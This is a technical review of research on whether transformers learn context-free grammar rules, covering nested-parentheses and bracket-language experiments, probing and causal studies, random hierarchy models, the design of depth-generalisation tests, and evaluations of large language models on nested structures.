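### What the grammars leave out

None of these grammars has unlimited recursion. Each level has its own symbols, so no nonterminal can occur inside itself, and every parse tree has the same depth. A comparable version of Nested Parentheses would nest to a fixed depth and use a different kind of parenthesis at each level. So the experiment can't show whether a network would apply a rule correctly at a depth it had never seen.

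The rules for each nonterminal are also equally likely, and no nonterminal in the hardest grammar has more than four rules, so every rule occurs often in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li left out very rare rules because learning them takes larger networks and longer training, and imperfectly learned rules would make the inner workings harder to study. Their English grammar excludes every rule that occurred fewer than 50 times in the source data. They report that the results also hold when the probabilities are unequal, as long as the imbalance isn't severe. But we can learn little from this evidence about rare rules, where the loss is least informative.

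Networks trained on clean text did poorly when the prompt contained errors. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each token in a prefix a 15 percent chance of being replaced with a random one, which changes about five tokens in a prefix of 50. They checked whether the network's continuation would have been valid after the original prefix. These networks succeeded about 30 percent of the time. Training on text with similar errors raised this to between 60 and 82 percent, depending on the type of error.

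This is weak evidence against rule learning, since most of the damaged prefixes are probably zero-probability prompts, for which the grammar defines no continuation. To succeed, a network has to guess the original prefix. The networks trained on errors succeeded only when they sampled the most probable tokens. When they sampled from their full probabilities after a damaged prefix, they always made further errors. They had learned that errors tend to occur together in the training text, and a low loss on that text requires learning this.

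### Bracket models without a visible stack

Bracket languages are easier to study than these grammars because the standard algorithm is simple. A program keeps a stack, a list that it changes only at one end, called the top. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. Some earlier studies found attention heads that attended from each position to the bracket on top of the stack, which looked as if the models were using this algorithm.

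Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings with two kinds of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied with the random seed. Across 40 seeds, the average difference between two networks' attention patterns on one test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.

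A two-layer transformer can provably generate these bracket languages perfectly even if it attends equally to every token. Suppose the first layer labels each bracket with its kind and depth, and the two brackets in a matched pair contribute opposite amounts to the average. In `[ ( ) (`, the matched pair in the middle cancels out. The average then contains only the brackets that are still open, each labelled with its depth, and later parts of the network can pick out the deepest. In transformers whose first layer works like this, such cancellation is also necessary for perfect predictions at every length. If a matched pair didn't cancel completely, enough copies of it would outweigh the rest of the string in the average.

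The average in a network like this contains the full contents of the stack, but nobody could tell that from its attention pattern. The result is evidence against inferring an algorithm from attention weights, and does not show that the network lacks the rule. The same caution applies to the boundary attention in Allen-Zhu and Li's networks.

Wen and colleagues found that how completely matched pairs cancelled inside a network was related to its accuracy on new strings. On strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times as long as those in training, accuracy fell well short of perfect and tended to be lower in networks with less complete cancellation. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on these strings. Ordinary training had evidently made pairs cancel well enough for short strings, where slightly incomplete cancellation does little harm.

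### Does the network use what a probe can read?

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, looked for a stack in the activations of one-layer transformers. They trained the models on balanced parentheses and on mixtures of up to six kinds of bracket, and their probes could predict the current depth of each kind. They also trained probes on randomised depths to check for memorisation, and accuracy fell to around chance.

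"Stack" is too strong a word here. In the mixtures, each kind of bracket has to balance separately but the kinds may cross, so ([)] is valid. A network needs only a count of the open brackets of each kind, not the order in which they opened. Nested Parentheses also requires only a count within a unit, and a probe that reads depth would succeed whether the network kept a count or a list of pending symbols.

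Tiwari and colleagues explicitly made no causal claim. A follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026), tested for a causal effect by removing the probe's main direction from the network's final activations. The share of strings that the network got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

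But Singh removed the direction just before the output layer, after the rest of the computation had finished. In this task, the output layer marks which tokens may come next, and a closing bracket is allowed only when the count for its kind is above zero. So the final activations of any network that solves the task must contain something closely related to depth. The experiment shows that the output layer uses this information, but the network might need only to distinguish zero from more than zero, and the result doesn't show how it computes either depth or that distinction.

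Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, came to a different conclusion about depth. Their two-layer transformers learned a language with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, and harder versions with up to 40 kinds and a depth of 18. The network has to close the most recently opened bracket first, so the order of the brackets matters. Probes could read depth from the activations moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions, but removing the directions the depth probe used did not reduce accuracy.

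The attention pattern mattered much more. When a network had to choose a closing bracket, its second layer put at least about 98 percent of its attention on the opening bracket at the top of the stack. Blocking that connection cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about one. Sharma and colleagues also fed a network a corrupted string and replaced its activations, one stage at a time, with those from the intact string. Replacing them before the second layer's attention did not help, but replacing them at that stage or later restored the correct answer every time.

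The networks probably use depth to find the right opening bracket and no longer need it afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also altered the signals that determine where the second layer attends, and found that the depth and distance directions help set those signals. The two-layer network that Yao and colleagues designed by hand works in much the same way. The trained networks' accuracy also stayed above 99 percent on strings that were longer or more deeply nested than those in training. The test covers only the choice of closing bracket, so the networks could still assign the wrong probability to further nesting, as the transformer that Schulz and colleagues trained on Nested Parentheses did.

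These networks had the kind of attention pattern that Wen and colleagues rarely saw. The number of bracket kinds may explain the difference. With two kinds and four levels, a network can fairly easily recover the open brackets from an average, but with 20 kinds and ten levels, it may be easier to look up the one bracket that matters. Neither paper tests this. Sharma and colleagues also trained the same architecture on template sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance for three of four random seeds, so the fourth network presumably had another way to find the answer.

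### How correlations reveal hidden categories

None of this explains how a network could discover categories that never appear in its training text. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues have studied this question since 2024 with the random hierarchy model, a family of simplified PCFGs whose rules are chosen at random.

Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, describe a grammar in which every level has $v$ symbols. Each symbol can expand in $m$ equally likely ways, always into the same number of symbols from the level below, and no two symbols share an expansion. In their example, the symbol a becomes either 0 0 0 or 1 0 1. They call these expansions synonyms because swapping them never makes a string invalid.

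A learner can find synonyms without seeing the symbol a. Once the grammar has chosen a, the rest of the string doesn't depend on how a expands, so tokens appear near 0 0 0 with the same frequencies as near 1 0 1. A learner that tabulates these frequencies can put the two triples in one category, rewrite the data in terms of the new categories, and repeat the process one level up. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a simple case of such grouping when they replaced each token of a grammar with a word drawn from a set. After training, words from the same set had similar internal vectors.

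Higher levels take more data because the relevant correlations are weaker. Each rule between a group of tokens and the token that the network has to predict blurs the connection, and the learner needs about $m$ times as many examples to see through it. For networks that predict tokens, the number of strings needed to find the categories at level $\ell$, counting up from the tokens, grows as

$$P_\ell \sim v\,m^{\ell+2}.$$

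*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a study of transformer activations, uses a five-level grammar with $v = 32$ and $m = 8$. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 16,000 strings for the first level of categories, 131,000 for the second, a million for the third and 8.4 million for the fourth. Korchinski and colleagues report that experiments with neural networks follow this pattern, with low-level categories appearing first as data grows.

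The steep rise comes partly from the training task. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the grammar, a learner that predicts its own categories instead of tokens needs only about $v\,m^3$ strings to learn all the categories below the root, however many levels there are. In the example, that would be about 16,000 strings, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

In the basic model, every parse tree has the same shape, so a learner doesn't have to find out where constituents begin and end. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, removed this simplification by letting rules produce either two or three symbols, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars. They worked out how much data an algorithm based on correlations would need, and found that the amounts convolutional networks and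 transformers needed grew in the same way. But the networks had an easier task than a language model, because each training string was labelled with its root symbol. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that, in the basic model, each layer of a convolutional network can learn a stand-in for one level's rules from such labelled strings.

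### Rules built out of patterns

In the random hierarchy model, matching patterns and learning rules can be the same process. Synonyms are fragments that the training data shows to be interchangeable, and Chang and colleagues define the basis of pattern matching in nearly the same way. A learner that keeps merging interchangeable fragments ends up with the grammar's nonterminals and rules.

Which patterns a network matches still makes a great difference. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compares this learner, which can summarise a long context with a few categories, with one that records which token follows each sequence of $n-1$ tokens. The second learner soon runs out of data because the number of such sequences grows exponentially with $n$.

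This makes the loss somewhat stronger evidence when we also know how much data the network saw. If a network gets near the entropy floor with far fewer strings than any table of sequences would need, it must have found a way to compress its contexts. Parley and colleagues argue similarly that networks that succeed at their task with so little data must have reconstructed the parse tree. The argument is weaker where a simpler, non-hierarchical explanation also fits the data. Cagnetta and colleagues point to earlier studies in which neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical explanation instead.

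The theory also describes a stage at which a network has learned only the simplest patterns. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained transformers to predict the last token of four-token strings generated by a related model. When each symbol had many possible expansions, the loss first fell to exactly that of the best bigram model. It stayed there until training had run for roughly a thousand times as many steps, then fell to the entropy floor as the network began to use the first two tokens. The time to reach the first stage grew in proportion to the number of symbols, and the time to reach the second grew as the cube of that number. When each symbol had only a few likely expansions, the network learned everything in a single stage. Someone who didn't know the entropy floor could easily have mistaken the long plateau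 for the end of training.

Recursion is a harder case for this account. A network that merged the interchangeable fragments a, (a) and ((a)) into one category, and used it at every depth, would have learned the recursive rule of Nested Parentheses. One that built a separate category for each depth would need new evidence at each new depth, and would imitate the rule only up to a bounded depth. The basic random hierarchy model can't show which is more likely, since each level has its own symbols and rules. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta used the same rules at both levels of their grammars, and the transformers still took far longer to learn to use the upper level when expansions were numerous. But the first stage required only the statistics of token pairs, so the networks may have completed it without learning a rule they could reuse.

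## How should a test on unlikely valid strings be built, and what can each result show?

Evidence from inside a network is hard to interpret, so many claims about what a model has learned still depend on tests of its behaviour. A test can distinguish the rule from a rival explanation only on strings where their predictions differ. Several published tests fail this condition, including the depth test that Schulz and colleagues ran on Nested Parentheses, which even a bigram model would pass.

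### Counting the closing parentheses

In Nested Parentheses, a model needs to count only to predict the tokens after the `a`. Suppose a string begins with $d$ opening parentheses, then an `a`, then $k$ closing parentheses. While $k$ is less than $d$, the next token must be a closing parenthesis. Once $k$ equals $d$, the string must either end or start a new unit.

The table compares the true grammar with two alternatives. The best possible bigram model always gives a probability of 0.8 to a closing parenthesis after another one, because that is how often one follows another in the language. The bounded-depth mimic has a counter that goes from 0 to 50. It ignores any parenthesis that would take the counter outside this range and otherwise makes the right predictions.

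| Opening parentheses ($d$) | Closing parentheses so far ($k$) | True probability of another closing one | Bigram model | Bounded-depth mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 49 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 60 | 50 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60 | 59 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

At depth 3, the test exposes the bigram model but not the mimic. At depth 60, the mimic is wrong only when $k$ is between 50 and 59. If an experimenter scored the 61 positions after the `a` separately, the mimic would get 51 right, or 84 percent, although it would never close the unit correctly. If the experimenter checked only whether the model stops after the last parenthesis, the mimic would pass, because its counter would already have been at zero for ten tokens.

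Another mimic might fail at a different point. For example, the depth-50 fault described earlier affects parentheses deeper than 50, so at depth 60 it would show up in the first ten closing parentheses. A good test therefore checks every value of $k$ and also lets the model write the whole ending by itself. An ending generated by the true grammar would always close the unit. The bigram model would write exactly the right number of closing parentheses 13 percent of the time at depth 3, and about 4 times in 10 million at depth 60.

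The training data may already include depth 60, since a million training units would include about two that reach it. With synthetic data, the experimenter can count the units that reach each depth and choose the test depths accordingly.

### Bracket tasks that a counter could solve

Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019), in *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*, reviewed earlier tests of whether recurrent networks can learn nested brackets and found that some allowed shortcuts. One test used a single kind of bracket, so a network only had to count. Another used several kinds, but the network only had to predict the last closing bracket of a complete string. That bracket always matches the outermost one still open, so a network could succeed by counting the depth and remembering which bracket had opened when the count was last zero, without remembering any of the brackets in between.

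Nested Parentheses has only one kind of parenthesis, so no test on this grammar can show whether a model could remember the order in which different kinds of brackets were opened.

Yu and colleagues trained LSTM-based networks on strings of up to 100 brackets of two kinds. The networks had to predict the next closing bracket or generate all the closing brackets needed to complete the string. The researchers did not score prompts that ended in an opening bracket, because the answer is then just that bracket's partner. The best network, which used attention to look back at earlier brackets, predicted the next one correctly 99.9 percent of the time and completed 97.8 percent of the strings when the test depths matched the training depths.

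On strings up to three times as deep as those in training, the network still predicted the next closing bracket well, but its completions got worse very quickly beyond the trained depth. In one example, a network trained up to depth 10 was given a string of depth 20. It got the first nine closing brackets right, but its attention no longer clearly picked out the right opening brackets. Testing only the next bracket would have led to the conclusion that the network had learned the language.

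### Choosing the test strings

A deep unit is also long, and its last parentheses come late in the string, so depth, length or position could cause a model's errors. To help find out which does, an experimenter can hold length and position fixed. A unit of depth 60 has 121 tokens and a unit of depth 10 has 21, so placing 100 tokens of ordinary units before the shallower one makes both strings end at the same position. A model that fails on both strings probably has trouble with length or position, while one that fails only on the deep unit has trouble with something inside it.

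The cause could be depth or distance. For each closing bracket, Yu and colleagues measured the number of brackets still open and the nesting depth and length of the text between it and its partner. Two of their weaker networks had almost the same overall accuracy, but one was sensitive to the number of open brackets and the other to the text between the partners. Nested Parentheses cannot fully separate these factors, because a pair of parentheses with $m$ pairs inside it always has $2m+1$ tokens between its ends. Separating them would require a grammar that allows several units side by side within the same parentheses.

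Pairing each valid string with almost valid ones also helps. After 60 opening parentheses and an a, the experimenter can compare an ending of 60 closing parentheses with endings of 59 and 61. A model that has learned only that closing parentheses come in long runs would give all three similar probabilities. Both invalid endings are necessary because a model could rank 60 above 61 just by favouring short strings, or above 59 just by favouring long ones. Randomly scrambled strings are less useful because a model can reject them without counting.

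The experimenter also has to decide whether to test at depths within the training range or beyond it. Testing within the range requires a gap, made for example by removing every unit of depth 20 to 25, about 1 percent of units, from the training data. A model with a separate memorised response for each depth would fail at the missing depths. But the mimic that counts to 50 would pass, so success would show only that the model can fill in between familiar depths. Testing beyond the deepest training example can expose a limit like the mimic's. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) mentions networks that trained on artificial sentences nested up to five deep and failed on deeper ones.

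Removing deep strings from the training data requires checking the depth throughout each string. Yu and colleagues sorted strings by their maximum depth rather than by the depth at the bracket being tested, so no training string exceeded the limit at any point.

Removing strings from the training data also changes the language the model is learning. If no training unit has a depth of 20 to 25, the symbol a never follows exactly 20 to 25 opening parentheses, so a model that gives it a low probability there has learned its data correctly. The experimenter can still test how the model closes such a unit, but must take the correct answer from the original grammar, because the altered training distribution gives these units zero probability. This problem does not arise for depths that are missing only because they are rare.

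### What counts as unseen

A string that never appeared in training may not require anything new of the model. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue that a test case is truly unseen only if it requires a new mapping from inputs to outputs.

In one study, researchers trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or returning the most frequent letter. They then tested the models on sequences of operations absent from training. But two different sequences can give the same result. If the most frequent letter in a string is a vowel, finding it before or after keeping only the vowels gives the same answer. A model that has learned one order can therefore get the other right on such strings without working out anything new.

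"Direct" models, which give only the final output, scored 70 percent when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4 percent when none did. For these figures, Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1 percent of inputs. When they required a 95 percent match, many partial equivalents stayed in the supposedly new part of the test, and accuracy on that part rose to 84 percent. A model that barely generalises could therefore score highly on a benchmark that ignores equivalence.

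In another experiment, each operation replaced letters according to a random one-to-one table, so no two sequences of operations had the same effect. Models that answered directly scored zero on new sequences, even those with only two operations. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were almost perfect.

The direct models' task was not impossible. Write $f_j f_i$ for applying operation $f_i$ and then $f_j$. Since each table is reversible, three other pairs of operations determine the missing one:

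$$f_j f_i = (f_j f_k)(f_l f_k)^{-1}(f_l f_i).$$

So the training data could determine the answer, unlike in the experiment where Chang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on steps it had never seen. The direct models simply did not infer it. (Chang and colleagues' $k$-coverage also concerns equivalence, but between fragments of data within a single task.)

By the standard of Pruthi and colleagues, predicting the next token after 60 opening parentheses is not new, because the correct probabilities are the same as after 3, but writing exactly 60 closing parentheses is new if no training unit had that depth. Applying their standard to nesting is tentative, because they studied only operations applied one after another and left hierarchical structures as an open question.

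### Scores, seeds and changed probabilities

The choice of score can hide an error or exaggerate it. Suppose a model gives the correct closing parenthesis a probability of 0.51 at every step. It gets a perfect score if the experimenter looks only at the most likely token, but it will almost never close a unit of depth 60 if the experimenter samples from its probabilities.

Measuring the error in probability reveals this fault but can make smaller ones look harmless. A model that gives each correct closing parenthesis a probability of 0.99 is off by only 0.01 per token, but it closes a unit of depth 3 correctly 97 percent of the time and a unit of depth 60 only 55 percent of the time. Accuracy on whole units therefore falls with depth even though the error per token is constant.

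Log-probabilities make such accumulation easy to see because they add up. Each of those tokens adds 0.0145 bits, so 60 of them add 0.87 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 55 percent. But a single very bad prediction can dominate an average of log-probabilities, since one token with a probability of a trillionth adds 40 bits. Reporting both measures at each depth avoids most of these problems. Separating invalid predictions from valid ones with the wrong probability is also useful.

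The test needs several seeds because models that differ only in their seed can learn different rules. Yu and colleagues averaged over ten runs, and Pruthi and colleagues over five. If five runs all fail, the training method's true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With ten failures out of ten, the limit is 26 percent. Results should include each run's score as well as the average.

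Retraining with different rule probabilities can show whether a model's depth limit comes from the data. If the nesting rule had a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the same strings would be valid and a model would have to close them in the same way, but the deepest of a million training units would be about 21 levels deep instead of 63. If the depth at which the model fails also fell by about two-thirds, the training data would be the likely cause. If it stayed the same, the architecture or the position encoding would be a more likely cause. Raising the probability to 0.95 would test the same idea, but the deepest units would then be about 270 levels deep, which is far too long for the 256-token window that Schulz and colleagues used.

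### Comparing whole continuations

A test for Nested Parentheses is easy to design because we know what a model must track. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a more general method for any language that can be described by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The method is based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that any two states of the smallest such machine for a language allow different sets of continuations.

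Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from this:

- **Compression.** Two beginnings that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. The test checks whether the model treats them alike.
- **Distinction.** Two beginnings that lead to different states should allow different continuations. The test checks whether the model accepts the ones that only one of the states allows.

A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main experiment.

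Nested Parentheses becomes a language of this kind once we set a maximum depth. The beginnings `((a` and `(((a)` both leave two parentheses open, so a model should treat them alike. `((a` and `(((a` leave different numbers open, but one or two closing parentheses can follow either. The difference appears only at the third token after these beginnings, where the string may end after `((a))` but not after `(((a))`. With 60 and 61 open parentheses, the difference appears only at the 61st token, so a test that looks one token ahead cannot detect it.

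Vafa and colleagues use a version of the game Connect 4 to show how misleading such a test can be. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column still has room. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99 percent of positions.

Their main experiment used routes through Manhattan, based on taxi records. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north or east. They trained transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes through a map with randomly altered distances, or on random walks. They also tested how the transformers handled detours, by replacing some of the transformers' turns with random valid ones.

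| Training routes | Next turn valid | Compression score | Distinguishing continuations accepted | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A probe could also read the current intersection from each transformer's activations more than 90 percent of the time. Yet the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk transformer's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

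The low scores for shortest routes should be interpreted cautiously, because the street map allows roundabout routes, but low probabilities for them are reasonable in a transformer trained only on efficient ones. This explanation does not apply to the random-walk transformer, which passed the compression test only half the time. Yet that transformer still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when three-quarters of its turns were detours. A map that is incoherent by this measure therefore does not always cause practical failures.

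Training on more varied data also helped with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on championship games did badly on both compression and distinction, while one trained on synthetic games did well, although the two had scored similarly on earlier kinds of test. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but its compression score was 21 percent.

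These tests are incomplete for a probabilistic grammar because they check only which continuations a model accepts. A model could pass them all while nesting with probability 0.7 instead of the grammar's 0.8.

### People and deep nesting

People also fail on deeply nested sentences, but linguists do not usually conclude that speakers don't know the rules. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge, which memory limits and distractions impair. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend both terms to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

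*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies* compared an Italian LSTM with native speakers on sentences that nest one subject-verb pair inside another, such as "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". Each verb has to agree with its own subject. In the control sentences, one pair followed the other, as in "The boy says that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters". Up to "watches", the two sentences differ by only one word, so length and position are almost the same. The LSTM made hardly any errors on the control sentences but very many on the inner verb of the nested ones when the two subjects differed in number.

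*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) then tested transformers, including a large version of GPT-2. They were nearly perfect when the inner subject and verb were next to each other, but scored below 50 percent, worse than guessing, when a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated the two. This suggests that they were following a misleading cue, such as the number of another noun. People also made more errors on these sentences, but stayed above chance. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2021 as *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*.

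But the comparison was uneven, as Millière explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). The people had received instructions, training examples and feedback, while the models had no preparation. In a 2024 study, Andrew Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test, and it then did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after their training.

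Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. But size alone seems unlikely to explain it, because Millière notes that GPT-3, another much larger model, also failed to beat chance on the longer nested sentences. Examples may also teach the pattern being tested, in addition to explaining the task. The same is true of the training given to people, so Lampinen's result supports the narrower conclusion that the original experiments did not establish a human advantage.

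A small transformer trained only on Nested Parentheses receives no instructions, so misunderstood instructions can't explain its errors. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that if language models have a competence at all, it lies in the probabilities they give to strings, and that their answers to prompts are performance. By that standard, a wrong probability at depth 60 is a failure of competence. Millière and Rathkopf leave room for another interpretation, that the network may contain a correct mechanism that a second mechanism disrupts.

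Someone could use that possibility to excuse any failure, unless researchers identify the obstacle, remove it without supplying new information about the grammar, and find that the model then succeeds. People can pass such a test, since someone who loses track of 60 parentheses can still match them with pen and paper. There would be similar evidence for a transformer if it closed deeply nested units correctly once researchers switched off an interfering attention head. Ahuja and colleagues uncovered a hierarchical rule in much this way, in a network that mostly got new questions wrong.

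### Reading the results

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor rule it out. The conclusion a result supports depends on which alternative explanations the test could have exposed. The table assumes that the model has to write complete endings at depths missing from its training data, that the experimenter controls for length and position, and that results are consistent across several seeds.

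| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Success at every depth in the test | The model can count beyond its training depths. A bigram model, or a mimic with a limit within the tested range, would have failed. | Success at greater depths, correct nesting probabilities, or an internal computation that matches the grammar's rules |
| Sharp failure at a certain depth | The model has a limit, like a counter that stops at 50. If the limit moves with the depth of the training data, the data are the likely cause. | The claim that the architecture cannot represent the rule, or that the model only memorised strings below the limit |
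| Gradual failure | If the error per token grows with depth, the model tracks depth less accurately as nesting increases. If only accuracy on whole units falls, a small constant error could explain it. | Any one cause, since architecture, training and data could all produce this pattern |
| Failure only beyond the context window | The model cannot use tokens that it does not receive, or positions for which it has no encoding. | Any conclusion about whether it has learned the rule |

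## Do the findings apply to large language models?

All of these tests rely on a known grammar, and nobody has a grammar for the text that large language models train on. These models also go through further stages of training, and many write out long reasoning before they answer. Because of these differences, only some conclusions about small transformers apply to large language models.

### What changes with size

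The synthetic experiments start from the premise that the model's loss is almost as low as it can get. We can't establish this for a large language model because we don't know the entropy floor of its training data.

Large language models also train on far more data, and the data are more varied. Nested Parentheses contains only one kind of nesting, while a large model's training data include brackets in code, formulas and web pages, as well as nested clauses in many languages. This variety may help large models learn general rules, as varied sentence structures did for Qin and colleagues' small transformers.

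After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems with checkable answers. Its probabilities are then no longer estimates of how often a text occurs. Rewarding the model for solving hard problems can also give rare, deeply nested cases as much weight as common ones, whereas the pretraining loss gives rare cases less weight.

But the loss from the first stage is still an average over tokens, even for a large model. Suppose that one token in ten million depends on tracking a deep stack of brackets, and that the model gives each such token a thousandth of the right probability. Its average loss rises by less than a millionth of a nat per token. Different computations can also produce the same loss, and a test can distinguish a rule from the alternatives only where their predictions differ.

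The small transformer's errors on deeply nested parentheses may have come from its architecture or position encodings, so we can't infer from them at what depth a large model would fail, or whether it would fail at all.

### Ten arithmetic problems

Schulz and colleagues also tested a large model, GPT-5.1 Instant, the quicker version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in what they call an anecdotal and tiny probe. They gave it five arithmetic problems of each of two kinds. One kind was a sum of 50 short expressions, each nested at most two deep, and the other was a single expression nested seven deep. The model got all five sums right but only two of the five deeply nested expressions.

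Ten problems are too few to establish a difference. If both kinds were equally hard and the model made three mistakes, there would be a one in twelve chance that all three fell among the deep expressions. The model may also have struggled with large fractions rather than nesting. The exact answer to the deep example that Schulz and colleagues print has a denominator of about 13 million. The answer to their shallow example has a denominator of only 1,260, although the sum has more operations (about 190, compared with about 125).

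The answer printed for the deep example, about 1.99, is also wrong. The expression equals about −565,500. This may be a copying error, but if Schulz and colleagues marked the model's answers against results like this one, the model's score of two out of five is unreliable.

GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering, solved every problem, taking three to four minutes on each. Schulz and colleagues note that it may have used a calculator or a program, which they regard as a departure from language modelling in the strict sense.

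*Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers* (2025), a larger study presented at a NeurIPS workshop, also found problems with depth. It tested general-purpose language models on formulas of propositional logic, which combine true and false statements with words such as "and" and "not". The models struggled with highly nested formulas, even after fine-tuning and even when they reasoned step by step or checked their own work. Small errors early in the reasoning carried through to the final answer. The researchers also trained models from scratch on formulas of limited depth. Large models trained on plenty of data extrapolated slightly to greater depths, but did not find compact shortcuts that would have solved the problem perfectly.

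### Applying a grammar stated in the prompt

A language model can learn a grammar from its training text, as the small transformers had to, or a user can write the grammar into the prompt. Success with a grammar given in the prompt shows that the model can apply rules it receives. Neither success nor failure on such a test shows whether the model has learned the rules of English or of a programming language from examples.

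*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 200 randomly generated grammars of up to 500 rules. Each prompt contained a grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, and the model had to decide whether the grammar could generate the string. Because the grammars were new, a model could not have memorised the answers. The invalid strings were random sequences of symbols, which are easier to reject than strings made invalid by one small change.

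The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4 percent, o4-mini 59.2 percent, and the other five between 48 and 54 percent. Accuracy fell sharply for strings between 5 and 15 symbols long, and all the models were close to chance on the largest grammars.

The models could often use the right method. For example, GPT-4.1 mini correctly derived a five-symbol string by applying the same recursive rule three times. As strings got longer, the GPT-4.1 models increasingly guessed from superficial features instead of building derivations. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

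Petty and colleagues also measured how much reasoning the models wrote. This should grow steeply with string length, but it peaked at around a tenth of the permitted maximum and then shrank. OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their output shrank in the same way, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models also began to guess. Shorter reasoning alone would not prove this, since a long random string may contain an obvious violation, but accuracy also fell, which makes the inference more convincing.

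Working through a large grammar in writing would also take a lot of text. According to the theory that Petty and colleagues cite, a transformer needs at least on the order of $G \cdot \ell^{1.7}$ written steps to handle every case, where $G$ is the number of rules and $\ell$ is the string's length. With 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is nearly 400,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. A conventional parsing program would do the same task almost instantly, so a model that can write and run code could avoid the problem.

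Petty and colleagues ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so their results don't show what current models can do.

### Working out the rules from examples

A prompt can also give examples of a language without stating its rules, which is closer to what a model faces in training. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) generated random languages that a machine with only three states can recognise. In one task, the model was given 30 valid strings and had to complete a new one. In the other, it was given a string with a 1 or a 0 after each symbol to show whether the string so far was valid, and had to predict the last label.

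They compared the models with a simple lookup method that predicts whatever usually followed the last five symbols. They also ran an exhaustive search over all three-state machines that fit the examples. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Completing a string | Predicting a label |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5, examples only | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5, told that the language has a three-state machine | 66.0 | 96.7 |
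| GPT-5, given the same structure as a story about rooms and portals | 87.5 | 96.6 |
| Exhaustive search | 100.0 | 96.4 |

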